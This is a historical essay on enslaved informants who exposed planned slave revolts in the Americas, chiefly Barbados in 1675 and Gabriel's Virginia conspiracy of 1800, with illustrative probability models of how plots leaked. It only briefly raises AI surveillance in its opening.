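# Enslaved informants, betrayed slave conspiracies, and whether AI surveillance could replace the informant

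## Why masters depended on being told

An informant in a slave society was an enslaved or freed person who reported on other enslaved or freed people to slaveholders or officials. Slaveholders in the Americas learned of many planned revolts this way, from Barbados in 1675 to Brazil in 1835, and rewarded some informants with freedom or money. Magistrates arrested, sometimes tortured and often executed the people whom informants and frightened prisoners named, and historians still disagree about how many of the plots were real. Later governments also ran networks of informants, and some now have AI surveillance, in which software transcribes, reads, links and ranks the messages, pictures and location records that machines collect. Whether it could replace informants depends on what informants did. Slavery shows their role unusually clearly, because slaveholders had nearly all the force but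 heard very little of what the people they owned said among themselves.

### Rule by a minority

Slave traders carried more than 11 million Africans to the Americas, and 90 percent of them lived and worked in the Caribbean and Brazil, according to Slavery and Remembrance's *Rebellions and Conspiracies*. This left whites heavily outnumbered on the sugar islands. In 1736 Antigua had 24,400 enslaved people, 85 percent of its population, and 3,800 whites, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Antigua's Disputed Slave Conspiracy of 1736*. Nevis, a smaller British island nearby, had about 1,500 white and 6,000 black inhabitants in 1725, nearly all of the latter enslaved, according to Zacek's *Reading the rebels*. The balance was closer on the North American mainland, though it could shift quickly. Kershaw, the inland South Carolina district around the town of Camden, had 4,706 whites and 2,530 enslaved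 people in 1800 and, after cotton plantations had spread there, 5,628 whites and 6,692 enslaved people in 1820, according to Lockley's *Foreshadowing Vesey* (2022).

The free minority ruled by force and by the fear of it. Whites held the guns, horses and ships, ran the courts, and killed suspected rebels slowly and in public. Antigua's planters formed militias, drilled regularly and tried to keep enslaved people from gathering at dances and markets. William Smith, a clergyman on Nevis in the 1730s, conceded that the island's laws were despotic but defended them on the ground that, by his estimate, blacks outnumbered whites nearly ten to one. A militia captain could attack rebels he could find, and a judge could hang a man whose name he had, but neither knew without being told who was planning a revolt. Where whites were about one person in eight, as on Antigua, learning of a general revolt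 on the day it began might have been too late.

The everyday controls tracked where enslaved people were, which helped masters catch runaways but did little to reveal a planned revolt. An enslaved person who left the owner's land commonly had to carry a pass, a written note of permission. Patrols of armed white men stopped people on the roads and searched cabins, backed by the militia, a part-time force of free men. An overseer could count the hands in a field and notice who was missing. Antigua's assembly in 1723 offered white men £3 for killing a runaway and £6 for taking one alive. The accounts of one Nevis estate for 1725 to 1736 list 26 runaways, one in eight of the labourers, and all but one came back, some by choice and some by capture. Patrols could also hear and break up a crowd at midnight. But a man who had agreed to revolt the next month was still in the field when the overseer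 counted, and he travelled on a valid pass or on one that a literate friend had written for him. Officials also enforced the restrictive laws unevenly, tightening them after a scare.

### What masters could not see or hear

At night, white people mostly could not hear what was said in the slave quarters. In the Nevis case of 1725, Mary Combs, a tailor's wife, swore that she had overheard an enslaved man, Soco, telling his owner about a conversation he had heard while passing a hut one evening. A guest had asked whether all the Negroes were going to rise against the white men, and the two men who lived there had said yes. This is thin evidence, third-hand by the time it reached a magistrate, but without Soco no white person would have known that the conversation had taken place. Masters occasionally eavesdropped themselves. *Extract of a Letter from Charlestown, of South Carolina*, written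 in June 1775, describes a master who "lay secreted" and heard two men mention a plan to destroy the white people and take the town. He had to hide near the right two men at the right moment, so this was not a practical way to watch a whole colony.

Differences in language and custom could keep whites from understanding even what enslaved people did in front of them. Many of the people enslaved on Antigua came from the Gold Coast, now Ghana, and spoke languages that few planters understood. In October 1736 a crowd that included whites watched a dance in a pasture near the capital. Kwaku Takyi, an enslaved man with a following among his countrymen, presided as a king. The planters called him Court, and Antiguans now call him Prince Klaas. The historian Michael Craton reads the dance as an Ashanti declaration of war that the white spectators mistook for a picturesque entertainment. Another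 historian, Kwasi Konadu, thinks it was a familiar ceremony for acclaiming a new leader. Specialists still disagree about what the dance meant, so a planter watching it had little chance of knowing. A South Carolina correspondent described a similar gathering in August 1730. *Extract of two letters from South Carolina* reports that alleged plotters met behind the town and held "a great dance" while they waited for others from the country.

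Worship and markets gave enslaved people with different owners a reason to meet. Methodist preachers in Camden had more than 500 black congregants by 1812, and when whites there uncovered a plot in 1816, they were dismayed to find that several of the accused were church members and one was a class leader, who headed a small religious study group. In the port of Charleston, South Carolina, black Methodists broke with the white congregation in 1817 and formed a church of more than four thousand members, which met with even less white oversight. *Denmark Vesey Trial* notes that black people could also gather at Charleston's Sunday market with little supervision. In *Power and Confession*, Spady (2011) argues that the markets were probably a hub for news between town and country, and he traces how family ties also carried news. A woman named Amaretta, for example, was married to one man in the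 alleged Charleston plot of 1822, had previously been married to another man whom her husband tried to recruit, and had a brother on a plantation twelve miles away. Her husband and former husband apparently talked over the plan at family meals, where a patrol would have noticed nothing unusual.

Masters also misjudged the people they watched most closely. Frank was the driver on a Nevis plantation, an enslaved man set over the other workers. He came under suspicion in 1725, when a witness said that the rebels meant to make him their captain. His overseer and other whites vouched for his loyalty and lobbied until the governor pardoned him in 1729. Within two years he had run away for good. His flight shows how little the whites who praised him knew about what he was thinking, though it does not prove that he had plotted anything.

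The historian Jason Sharples writes in a book extract published in Princeton Alumni Weekly that magistrates were "helpless to know anything" about a possible rebellion unless they learned it from an enslaved person. He adds that they heard African voices imperfectly and wrote down what matched their own ideas of a revolt. So masters depended on enslaved people both to tell them that a plan existed and to explain what it was and who belonged to it.

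### Who told, and under what pressure

Some informants volunteered, reporting before anyone had arrested or threatened them. George Wilson, an enslaved Methodist in Charleston, is a well-documented example. In June 1822 his friend Joe LaRoche brought Rolla Bennett, an enslaved servant of the state's governor, to tell him about a coming revolt. Wilson refused to join, wept, urged both men to keep out of it, and then persuaded LaRoche to go with him to Wilson's master. Spady gives Wilson's and LaRoche's statements particular weight because no one had jailed either man and because LaRoche's account made him look half-guilty. This makes it likely that Bennett said what they reported, but how much of it was true remains uncertain.

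A planted informant went back among the plotters, on a master's or an official's instructions, to learn more. A volunteer could become a plant, as Scipio did. Scipio, a skilled mason whom the planter James Chestnut owned, reported the Camden plot of his own accord in the middle of June 1816. Chestnut consulted the governor and, instead of arresting anyone, persuaded Scipio to join the plot's inner circle and pass on the details. Two weeks later, parties of white men simultaneously seized 17 suspects working in the fields. They took Scipio into custody too, because leaving him out of the arrests would have exposed him as the informant.

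A coerced witness was a suspect who testified against others under torture or threat of death, often to save his or her own life. On Antigua in 1736, the magistrate Robert Arbuthnot obtained 32 confessions by interrogation and occasionally by torture, and the court later convicted 132 people. In Charleston in 1822, William Paul, whom the first informant had identified, named two people soon after his arrest and said more after a week in solitary confinement. Coerced witnesses supplied most of the detail in the large cases, and they had the strongest reasons to invent it. Any account of a slave conspiracy therefore needs to distinguish their testimony from that of people who came forward freely, which the courts seldom did.

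### What counted as a conspiracy, and who wrote it down

A conspiracy was an agreement to revolt, and a court could punish the agreement even if nobody had taken up a weapon. In 1822 South Carolina still used the English common law definition it had adopted in 1712. That definition set no minimum number of members, and Spady sees no reason why three people could not have made a conspiracy, though they would apparently have needed to swear an oath or form some other alliance. LaRoche himself may have come close to meeting it by telling Bennett that he would join if the rebels passed his house. Midway through the Charleston trials, the judges sorted the guilty into two classes. They reserved death for ringleaders and for those who had declared their membership, helped with money or arms, or regularly visited the organisers for news. People who had only sent word of their support faced transportation,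 meaning banishment beyond the United States.

An agreement of this sort leaves few traces outside the memories of those who made it. Searchers on Antigua never found a store of weapons or the barrel of gunpowder that the plotters were supposed to use to blow up a ball. In Charleston, wardens searched the trunks of the first two men accused, found only a puzzling letter and let both go. Later testimony led the court to hang one of them, Peter Poyas, as a ringleader. A rumour could therefore grow into a conspiracy scare, a wave of arrests and trials over an alleged plot, without much physical evidence either way. Officials in British North America and the Caribbean investigated dubious rumours of revolt twice as often as revolts occurred, according to Penn Press's summary of Sharples's data in *The World That Fear Made*. How many of those rumours had any basis is a separate dispute.

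Nearly all the surviving evidence comes from the masters' side. Enslaved people left almost no writings of their own, as Zacek points out, and would hardly have put plans for a revolt on paper. At Camden seven white men heard each case. Their record names the witnesses but omits their testimony, and it lists a plea of not guilty for every prisoner. White residents, however, wrote in letters that the condemned men had confessed freely. Lockley suggests that the men confessed only after the trials, perhaps to visiting ministers, but no record of such talks survives. At Charleston the judges shut out the public and took testimony without the accused in the room. The two surviving manuscripts of those trials are a clerk's later copies, not word-for-word notes. Officials also deliberately left witnesses' names out of the published report, and Charleston printers sometimes disguised the word "Negroes"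 with asterisks to avoid drawing enslaved readers' attention.

### Governor Bennett's argument

Thomas Bennett, who was governor of South Carolina in 1822 and owned several of the accused, accepted that there had been a plot in Charleston but not that its alleged leader, the free black carpenter Denmark Vesey, had enlisted thousands of plantation workers. He argued that whites could generally count on the "treachery" of some of those involved, who would give a plot away out of "fidelity and attachment", and so "an extensive conspiracy cannot be matured in this state". Niles' Weekly Register printed a letter he wrote about the affair in *Servile Conspiracy in S. Carolina* that September. According to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Bennett, Thomas, Jr*, he rebuked the Charleston authorities before the legislature in November for the mass executions.

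A revolt strong enough to win needs many recruits, and any one of them knows enough to ruin it by talking. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 1% chance of telling, independently of the others. A plot of 10 people would then stay secret about 90% of the time, a plot of 100 about 37% of the time, and a plot of 500 less than 1% of the time. Real recruits did not decide independently, and organisers did not choose them at random. The Charleston planners approached kin and friends, which should have lowered the risk, but a friend's friend exposed them.

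Bennett had reasons to play the plot down, since the court was hanging men he owned and he was quarrelling with the city over its methods. Lockley thinks he was also drawing on experience. Bennett had been Speaker of the state House in 1816, when legislators heard the full story of Camden. Isaac, one of the enslaved men at Camden, had reached the same conclusion. He told his interrogators that the rising would be a good scheme if it could succeed, but that Negroes were "so deceitful that it would not do". *Black Collaboration during American Slavery*, a study of informants in the United States before the Civil War, calls them "vital to the maintenance of the institution of slavery".

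The argument's weak point is that Bennett was generalising from plots that someone had reported, and he would never have heard of a plan that its members quietly dropped. Some plots also did not leak in time. Rebels on the Danish island of St. John killed the garrison in 1733 and held the island for most of a year, and officials on Barbados believed that the plotters they caught in 1675 had kept their secret for as long as three years. Bennett's claim holds up better as a statement of probability, and it leaves open how many people would die before the truth came out.

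In all the cases below, masters depended on information from someone in the ruled population. Antigua in 1736 fits least well, because a magistrate grew suspicious of "insolence" in the streets before any enslaved person gave him details. The sources are Zacek for Nevis, Smithsonian magazine for both Antigua entries, Lockley for Camden and Spady for Charleston.

| Date | Place | Who told | What followed |
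|---|---|---|---|
| 1675 | Barbados | Fortuna, an enslaved woman in a planter's household | Courts executed more than 30 people |
| 1725 | Nevis | An enslaved person who had overheard talk of a rising told the owner | The governor had two people burnt to death and jailed ten |
| 1729 | Antigua | One of the people enslaved by the legislator Nathaniel Crump | The court had three people burned alive and a fourth hanged, drawn and quartered |
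| 1736 | Antigua | An enslaved person who answered a magistrate's inquiries, then coerced witnesses | The authorities executed 88 people |
| 1800 | Virginia | Two enslaved men, Tom and Pharoah, told their owner | The state hanged about 26 men |
| 1816 | Camden, South Carolina | Scipio, first a volunteer and then a planted informant | Whites arrested 17 men and hanged six |
| 1822 | Charleston, South Carolina | Peter Prioleau, then George Wilson and Joe LaRoche | The authorities hanged 35 men and transported 38 |
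| 1835 | Salvador, Brazil | Guilhermina Rosa de Souza, a freed African woman, told a neighbour | A police search set off the revolt early, and troops crushed it within hours |

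## How recruiting exposed a plot, as in Gabriel's conspiracy of 1800

Gabriel's conspiracy is a good test of Governor Bennett's claim that a large plot could not stay secret. In 1800, enslaved men in and around Richmond, Virginia's capital, planned to seize the city. They recruited from spring until the end of August and had reached at least six towns before Virginia's governor learned of the plan. Letters and trial testimony show how word spread and who passed it on, though most of the testimony comes from men trying to save their own lives.

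### The plan for Richmond

Gabriel, the leader, was a literate blacksmith in his twenties owned by the planter Thomas Henry Prosser. He lived on Prosser's plantation six miles outside Richmond but regularly worked in the city for wages (Egerton 1990, *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800*). Richmond had just under 6,000 residents, half of them black, and about a fifth of the black residents were free. A skilled slave who hired out his own time typically paid his owner an agreed sum, kept the rest of his earnings and moved about with little supervision. Gabriel first recruited men like these.

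The rebels planned to kill Prosser and some of his neighbours on the night of Saturday 30 August and then gather at the Brook bridge, on the road to the city. One hundred men would hold the bridge. Another hundred would follow Gabriel to the Capitol, where they expected Robert Cowley, the free black doorkeeper, to give them guns. Fifty more would set fire to the warehouse district to draw white residents away. The rebels would also take the governor, James Monroe, hostage and bargain for their freedom.

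Witnesses disagreed about how much killing the rebels planned. Gabriel's brother Solomon, under sentence of death, told two magistrates that the rebels would spare only inhabitants who begged for quarter and agreed to fight for them (*Confession of Solomon*, James Monroe's Highland, 2022). In Encyclopedia Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel (October 6, 1800)*, another man from the plantation, known as Prosser's Ben, testified that if the whites conceded freedom, Gabriel would "dine and drink with the merchants of the City".

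The three parties totaled only 250 men. Holding Richmond against the state militia would have taken many more, and Gabriel counted on men in Petersburg and Norfolk to rise once they heard the attack had begun. He also hoped poor whites would join him. Solomon said his brother chose the moment because the government had recently discharged a number of soldiers. Egerton thinks that year's bitter presidential election also mattered because it led Gabriel to believe that the whites were about to fight each other.

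### How the recruiters worked

Gabriel and the other early leaders started cautiously. They asked men whether they would join a "free mason society" to fight the whites for their freedom. They swore nobody to secrecy, but avoided slaves who were close to their owners or who spent most of their time in the countryside. Sam Byrd Jr., one of the most active recruiters, hired himself out for most of the summer so he could travel. He enlisted his father in Hanover Town and two free uncles in Petersburg, 25 miles south of Richmond. He went as far as Charlottesville, 65 miles northwest of Richmond, where he recruited a black mail carrier to take messages between the two towns. Jacob, an enslaved ship's captain, carried word between Petersburg and Norfolk.

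Prosser's Ben testified that the plotters often met at the planter William Young's place "under pretext" of going to hear preaching, and also at a fish feast and at barbecues, according to the Library of Virginia's *Evidence adduced against Solomon the property of Thomas Henry Prosser*. They also talked at the smithy where Solomon was turning scythe blades into swords, and on the day of a barn-raising. Members paid small sums towards drink for new recruits, with Gabriel once giving three shillings and a man named Ned sixpence.

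This method worked well for reaching townsmen but poorly for reaching field hands. Gabriel believed that nearly all the black people in Richmond were with him, but he shook his head when someone asked how he was getting on in the country. In Egerton's reading, Gabriel knew that rural recruits were more likely to tell an owner but decided that he needed them anyway. On 10 August, after a child's funeral at Young's plantation, he invited people to drink grog at the spring and described the whole plan to them. He asked those who would join to stand and the others to sit. His men then went through the crowd collecting names and marks on a sheet of paper.

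Anyone who refused by sitting down had already heard the date, the targets and the leader's name, and had refused in front of witnesses. The recruiters understood the danger. One of them, Ben Woolfolk, recruited on 24 August at Littlepage's Bridge in Caroline County, according to the Historical Marker Database's *Gabriel's Rebellion*. He later testified that two men at a meeting had threatened to tell the whites, and that several plotters chased them, intending to kill them. When the plotters caught up, the two denied meaning to tell anyone. Other witnesses said that recruiters had threatened to kill any black person who refused to join.

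Nobody knows how many people had heard of the plan by the end of August. Gabriel claimed nearly 10,000 men. Byrd told the crowd at the spring that he had enlisted 500, but Egerton thinks he was exaggerating to steady nerves. Solomon expected 1,000 to turn out on the night. Barry, in *Gabriel's Rebellion*, reports that historians' estimates of how many took part range from 200 to 5,000. The Library of Virginia's *Gabriel's Conspiracy* more cautiously describes the plot as known to hundreds of enslaved people across central Virginia.

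### The reports of 30 and 31 August

On 30 August two enslaved men, Pharoah and Tom, found Mosby Sheppard, a white man from Prosser's neighbourhood, alone in his counting room and closed the door behind them. They told him that enslaved people were going to rise, kill Prosser and two neighbours, and take Richmond and its arms. Then they stopped, "appearing much agitated". When Sheppard questioned them, they said the rising was planned for that night and its leader was Prosser's Gabriel. Sheppard reported this to the governor in *Letter from Mosby Sheppard to James Monroe (August 30, 1800)*, adding that he had no doubt it was true. Pharoah and Tom had volunteered the information, and the state later bought and freed them.

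Monroe gave his own account to the legislature that December, in *Governor James Monroe's Annual Address to the Virginia Assembly* (transcribed 2022). By his account, Sheppard warned him at about two in the afternoon. He posted 30 men at the penitentiary, where the state kept its arms, 20 at the powder magazine and 15 at the Capitol, and sent cavalry to patrol the roads from Prosser's estate. Towards evening an extraordinary rainstorm began, which washed away bridges and cut Prosser's neighbourhood off from the city. The only odd thing the cavalry's commander noticed was that all the black people he passed were leaving town on a Saturday night, when they usually came in.

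Gabriel postponed the uprising and sent word to meet the next night at Prosser's tobacco house. The guards stayed in place, and again nothing happened. Monroe wrote that he was "on the point of concluding there was no foundation for the alarm" when William Mosby, one of the neighbours on the list of intended victims, came with other gentlemen and convinced him that the plot was real.

Mosby's own informant was a woman he enslaved, whose name he did not record. She came to him on Sunday morning, when he had just lain down at home after a stormy night on patrol. Her first words were "You must not tell." *William Mosby to Governor James Monroe, September 1800* reports that she said three or four hundred people, some from town and some from the country, were to meet near Prosser's. She said they had failed to meet the night before and would try again that night.

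At almost the same time as Sheppard's warning, an enslaved man in Petersburg also told his owner, Benjamin Harrison, that slaves and free blacks intended to rise. Daniel, who belonged to William Barton, testified that a drunken plotter told him on 29 August that 1,000 men would meet the following night, and that he reported this to his overseer. In all, at least five people reported the plot to whites, in places up to 25 miles apart, most of them within about two days.

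### Arrests and trials

Monroe advised Mosby's party to jail every slave they had good cause to suspect, and put the evidence before his council on 2 September. That evening the neighbours brought in about 20 men, more than the jail could hold, and some of the swords made from scythe blades. Monroe had hoped to deal with the affair quietly, and he wrote in his *Letter from James Monroe to Thomas Jefferson (September 15, 1800)* that he had kept it secret for as long as he could, until defending the town required a show of force. From 9 September he called regiments into the city and paraded them daily on the Capitol square.

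Trials began on 11 September in Virginia's court for slaves, which had five justices, no jury and no appeal except to the governor. The state hanged five men on 12 September and five more on the 15th. Most of the evidence came from coerced witnesses. Woolfolk, whom whites had seized outside Richmond, offered the magistrates "important discoveries" in return for a pardon. He admitted that he was a novice and that the leaders told members the details "according to their rank", so he knew little about the plot's extent. But he had seen Byrd's list of recruits and could repeat names from it, and on 19 September the authorities arrested a number of black people in Richmond. Six of the organisers, including Gabriel, had kept such lists, so a prisoner who had read one could expose people he had never recruited.

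Prosser's Ben testified in case after case, and the defence occasionally found a weak point in his evidence. He said that he had met Isham, whom William Burton owned, at the Brook bridge at about noon on the day of a barbecue, and that Isham's brother George had joined them soon afterwards. Burton swore that George had driven his family to a sermon that day and had not brought them home until half past one or two. Another witness placed both brothers at the bridge only after three. The justices acquitted Daniel, whom Nathaniel Wilkinson owned, when Ben could say only that Gabriel had called Daniel one of his party. Both cases are in the Library of Virginia's *CommonWealth against Sundry Negroes Sept 15 1800*.

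These men's testimony is not the only evidence of a plot. Pharoah, Tom and Mosby's informant spoke before anyone was in custody, and they agreed with the later witnesses on the meeting place and the march on Richmond. Searchers also found weapons, unlike on Antigua. The size of the plot and whether it had outside help are much less certain. Several witnesses said two Frenchmen had joined it. Egerton believes them and argues that Monroe withheld papers that would have embarrassed his party, which its opponents already thought too friendly to France. Other historians doubt that any white man took part.

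Egerton counts 27 deaths, including Jacob, who hanged himself in custody. Barry gives 44 hangings. Egerton's figure is more reliable because he checked the death certificates against the state's payments to the owners of condemned slaves.

### How Billy gave Gabriel away

Gabriel was still at large after the first hangings, and the state was offering $300 for him. On a Sunday in mid-September he hailed the schooner *Mary*, which had run aground four miles below Richmond, and one of the black crewmen brought him on board. He said his name was Daniel and that he was free, but he had no papers. The captain, Richardson Taylor, had once been an overseer and must have known that a free black man could not travel without them. Two of his crew, Isham and Billy, told him they thought the passenger was the man in the reward notice. Taylor did nothing for eleven days and sailed past several places where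 he could have had Gabriel arrested.

At Norfolk Taylor sent Billy ashore, where Billy told a young blacksmith he knew, named Norris, about Gabriel. Someone in the shop heard about it and sent for two constables, who went aboard at about two o'clock and took Gabriel. This account comes from *Thomas Newton to Governor James Monroe, 24 September 1800*, which Newton wrote from Norfolk after questioning those involved. Egerton writes that Billy recognised Gabriel on the docks, and Barry describes Billy as a free man. Newton is the better authority on both points, and he states that Billy belonged to Miles King of Hampton. In *John Moss to [Governor James Monroe?], 28 September 1800*, Moss calls the man Will King and says he received the information directly from him.

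Billy had reasons to want official goodwill. The authorities had once locked him up in Richmond on suspicion, and his brother was in jail at Hampton. He and Isham had watched the hangings before they sailed, and they told Newton they would have helped seize Gabriel in the hope of a reward.

What Billy received is less certain. Executed Today (2010), a history blog, says Virginia paid him $50 of the promised $300. Neither letter mentions a sum, but both are consistent with a small one. Newton hoped the constables would get the reward and asked only that Billy have "some reward" as well, and Moss left the amount to the governor. The court tried Gabriel on 6 October, and he was hanged four days later without naming anyone who was still free.

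### The storm and the informants

The Library of Virginia states that the storm "aborted" the plot, while Henrico County's *Gabriel's Rebellion* credits the storm and the informants equally. The storm stopped the rebels from meeting on 30 August, and probably only a successful patrol could otherwise have stopped that meeting in time. But a flooded creek delays a march by only a day or two, and Gabriel had already set a new meeting for the next night. Without informants, he could have tried again against a city that suspected nothing. James Callender, a jailed journalist, estimated that Richmond could muster four or five hundred men, of whom no more than thirty had muskets.

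Even on a dry night, the informants' warnings would probably have defeated the plan, though perhaps not prevented bloodshed. By evening Monroe had 65 men at the three buildings the rebels meant to surprise. Some plotters were ready to go ahead regardless. Pharoah testified that Solomon asked him that day whether the Richmond cavalry were out, and said the rebels had to go forward even if the whites had discovered them. How they would have fared depends on how many would have come, which is unknown.

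The rain also hindered the whites. It kept Mosby and his men from joining the cavalry, who might otherwise have caught the rebels as they assembled. Because nothing happened for two nights, Monroe nearly sent his guards home. A plotter who signed himself A.W. was still hopeful on 20 September, when he told friends in Gloucester County to "keep still yet" until a leader came. His letter, *"A.W." to "deer frind," 20 September 1800*, was found on a road there. By then, arrests based on what informants had told their owners had broken up the group around Prosser's, so Gabriel could not try again after the storm ruined his best night.

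### The arithmetic of secrecy

The earlier illustration gave each recruit a single chance of talking. A more useful version adds time. Let p be the chance that any one person who knows the secret tells the authorities in a given month. That person stays silent for the month with probability 1 − p. If n people know, and each decides independently, all of them stay silent for the month with probability (1 − p)^n. Over t months the probability becomes:

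(1 − p)^(n × t)

The table gives the chance that nobody tells if p is 0.1%. At that rate, someone who knew the secret would keep it for more than eighty years on average.

| People who know | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| 100 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 500 | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. No one has measured p for any real conspiracy, and a value ten times higher or lower would be easy to defend. Whatever the value of p, the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the time they must keep the secret, so a plot is as likely to be exposed with 500 people over one month as with 100 people over five months. At p = 0.1%, the chance of secrecy falls to 50% after about 690 person-months, which is nearly five years for a group of 12 and three weeks for a group of 1,000.

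Recruiting late therefore gives a plot a better chance of staying secret. A hypothetical plot that grows from 10 people in April to 50 in May, 100 in June, 200 in July and 500 in August has a 42% chance of lasting through August, compared with 8% if all 500 had known from April. By this reasoning, Gabriel's meeting at the spring three weeks before the rising made sense, because it brought in many people at once and gave them little time to talk.

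### Where the formula goes wrong

Gabriel's recruiters began with the people least likely to tell and moved on to riskier ones as they needed more men, so the average recruit's chance of telling rose as the plot grew. Suppose that 100 carefully chosen men each have a 0.02% chance of telling in a given month, and 400 later recruits each have a 0.3% chance. The first group would keep the secret for a month with probability 98%, and the whole 500 with probability 29%. Nearly all the risk comes from the later recruits, so choosing the first hundred well does little to reduce it.

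Counting members also leaves out many of the people who know about a plot. Mosby's informant could describe the meeting place and the numbers, though nothing in his letter suggests that anyone had recruited her. Barton's Daniel heard from a drunken plotter, who had heard from Gabriel's wife, Nanny. People who refuse to join are a particular risk, because they know enough to tell, have no share in the plot's success and may fear its members. If 250 people had refused and each had a 1% monthly chance of telling, the chance that none of them told within a month would have been 8%. Threats may lower or raise each person's chance of telling. The two men whom the plotters chased from the meeting denied everything when caught, and there is no record that they told anyone. But a person who expects to die for refusing has a strong reason to ask the whites for protection.

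People also don't decide independently. Pharoah and Tom went to Sheppard together. Plotters share leaders, kin and fears, which can make silence more common than the formula predicts. Suppose that half of all plots are so disciplined that no one ever tells, and that in the other half each person's monthly chance of telling is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 people would keep a secret for three months about half the time, instead of 5% of the time. A big plot that stayed secret is therefore less unlikely than the formula implies, and the formula is a poor basis for estimating how many such plots there were.

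The timing in Virginia also doesn't fit a constant monthly chance of the plot being reported. The known reports came on or around the chosen day, after word had travelled from town to town for months. One likely reason is that the date forced a decision. Someone who disliked the plan could ignore it in July, but by 30 August silence meant letting the killing begin that night. There may also have been earlier leaks that came to nothing. Monroe had mentioned local fears of an insurrection to Jefferson in the spring, and no arrests followed. A report harms a plot only if the listener believes it and acts, and even Sheppard's warning, which came from men he had known for years, needed a second report to back it up.

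These corrections change the numbers a good deal, and not all in the same direction. With any of them, though, an organiser who adds people still adds risk. Twelve men could have kept the secret for years but were too few to take Richmond. Gabriel needed 250 for the first night alone, and to find them he had to describe the plan to people who might say no.

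## Why some enslaved people told, from Barbados in 1675 to Charleston in 1822

Hundreds of people in central Virginia heard something about Gabriel's plan, and at least five reported it to whites. As far as anyone knows, the others who wanted no part in it kept quiet. Historians have attributed informants' decisions, in Virginia and elsewhere, to loyalty, self-interest, religion or fear, often based on a few sentences that a white official wrote down. For Barbados in 1675, the evidence comes from an anonymous pamphleteer who may never have met the informant. There is more evidence for Charleston in 1822, where three informants gave their own accounts and two of them testified in court.

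### The informant's choice

Someone who had heard of a plan without joining it could tell a white person or say nothing. Silence was risky. If somebody else told, magistrates would ask who had known, and a frightened prisoner might give them the listener's name. If nobody told, the rising would go ahead, and whites might kill the listener in putting it down, along with relatives who had known nothing. Leaving aside the chance that the rising succeeded, the risk of dying through silence was roughly:

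e × k + (1 − e) × d

Here e is the chance that somebody else tells first, k is the chance that the authorities then execute the listener for having known, and d is the chance that the listener dies if the rising goes ahead. Nobody can measure these chances, so the values below are invented. Take k as 10%. A listener who expects whites to crush the rising and kill widely might put d at 30%. The risk of death from staying silent is then 28% if there is a 10% chance that somebody else will tell, and 12% if that chance is 90%. This listener has most reason to speak when nobody else seems likely to. A listener who expects to live through the rising might put d at 5%, and the risk then rises from 5.5% to 9.5% as the chance that somebody else will tell goes from 10% to 90%. So fear of the rising and fear of the authorities can push people to tell in opposite circumstances.

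Telling also got people killed, often the informant's friends. Here again a lot depended on e, because a report added deaths only if the plot would otherwise have stayed secret. Someone who was sure that another person would talk by Saturday could tell on Friday with an easier conscience. No informant is on record as reasoning in these terms, though several expressed parts of this reasoning.

Informants also had to think about revenge. William Paul was the first Charleston prisoner to name others. Edwin, who had the same owner, testified that another suspect had told him Paul would run "a great risk of his life" if he went out, according to the College of Charleston's *Court Proceedings and Testimony regarding the Denmark Vesey Rebellion*. Whites also might not believe a report. A Barbados act of October 1692, transcribed by the University of New Brunswick, let justices impose any punishment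 short of death or maiming on a slave who could not prove an accusation.

Informants could still hope for a reward and an owner's protection. Brewer and Fischer note in *A Conspiracy to end colonial rule* that slaveholders on Barbados rewarded people who exposed plots, and even some who had only refused to join one. Freedom was sometimes part of the reward, but it could mean leaving family behind. The act of 1692 provided for a freed informant's passage and offered a smaller sum in cash to anyone who preferred to stay with a master or family and remain a slave.

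Many people neither joined a plot nor reported it. Patrick, an enslaved man in Charleston, told the court that a recruiter had stopped him in the street about five months earlier and asked him to join a company. He answered that he "did not want death to take me yet" and walked off. Another man, Pompey, said that Denmark Vesey had asked whether his master kept arms in the house, and that he was so afraid of Vesey that he avoided him afterward. Neither man claimed to have warned any white person. Both had good reason to exaggerate their distance from the plot, because the judges hearing them were sentencing people to hang.

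Both seem to have survived. In *An Account of the Late Intended Insurrection* (1822), James Hamilton, the city's intendant, or mayor, listed everyone arrested. A man who is probably the same Patrick was released after two days, and the court acquitted a Pompey with the same owner. It also acquitted another Pompey, whom a witness had seen with the plotters, neither agreeing nor objecting. In Charleston, then, people who had only heard of the plot often survived, but nobody deciding in May whether to speak could have known that.

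### Anna on Barbados, 1675

*Great Newes from the Barbadoes*, a pamphlet printed in London in 1676, contains the fullest account of how the Barbados plot was discovered. Its author blamed people from the Gold Coast, whom the English called Coromantees. They meant to crown an old man named Coffee as king, sound trumpets of elephant tusk and gourd from the hills, burn the sugar cane and cut the planters' throats. They had kept the plan even from their wives.

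Anna, called Fortuna in other accounts, was a house servant of Gyles Hall, a planter and justice. According to the pamphleteer, she was in the garden when she overheard a Coromantee of about 18, also enslaved by Hall, talking with another man as they worked nearby. The young man said he would have no part in killing the white people and would tell his master. Anna called over the fence to ask what they were discussing so earnestly, and he told her freely that the Coromantees planned to kill all the whites on the island within a fortnight. She went straight to her master and mistress and told them, adding that it was a "great Pity" that such good people should die.

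That remark is the only evidence of her motive, and it is weak. The author probably got the story by letter or word of mouth, since he says he knew Barbados shortly before the discovery, and he was still waiting for details of the later executions when he wrote. His readers were in England, and he closes by calling Barbados the "finest and worthiest Island in the World". A servant who ran to save her kind owners made a reassuring contrast with plotters he calls "ungrateful wretches". Brewer and Gemmell, in *Barbados Slave Rebellion*, write that the pamphlet portrayed her as submissive and deferential, and that other writers repeated the story through the eighteenth century. They conclude that we cannot know what she was thinking.

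Even taken at face value, the scene fits several motives. Anna may have been fond of the Halls, or she may have expected the rising to bring slaughter on everyone around her. The plotters had not trusted their own wives, so a woman in the planter's house had no place in the plan and perhaps little to hope from it. She may also have feared that the young man would go to Hall first and mention their talk over the fence, exposing her as a servant who had known of a planned massacre and said nothing. On that reading e was close to 1, so she had much to fear from silence and would add little harm by speaking. One sentence that a stranger attributed to her is not enough evidence to choose between these motives.

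The young man has had much less attention than Anna, although she knew nothing of the plot when he declared that he would reveal it. Hall sent for him, and he named several of Hall's slaves and others on neighbouring plantations. The pamphleteer does not name him or say whether he spoke freely or because Hall had frightened him. If he spoke freely, the person who did most to break the plot was a Coromantee field or garden worker whom the plotters had trusted with the secret.

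The pamphleteer writes that the court first executed 17 people, burning six alive and beheading eleven, and later executed 25 more, for a total of 42. He adds that five others hanged themselves to avoid trial and more than sixty were still in custody. Brewer and Gemmell write that the authorities executed at least 35, which is compatible with his total. The pamphleteer admits that he had no details about the last 25.

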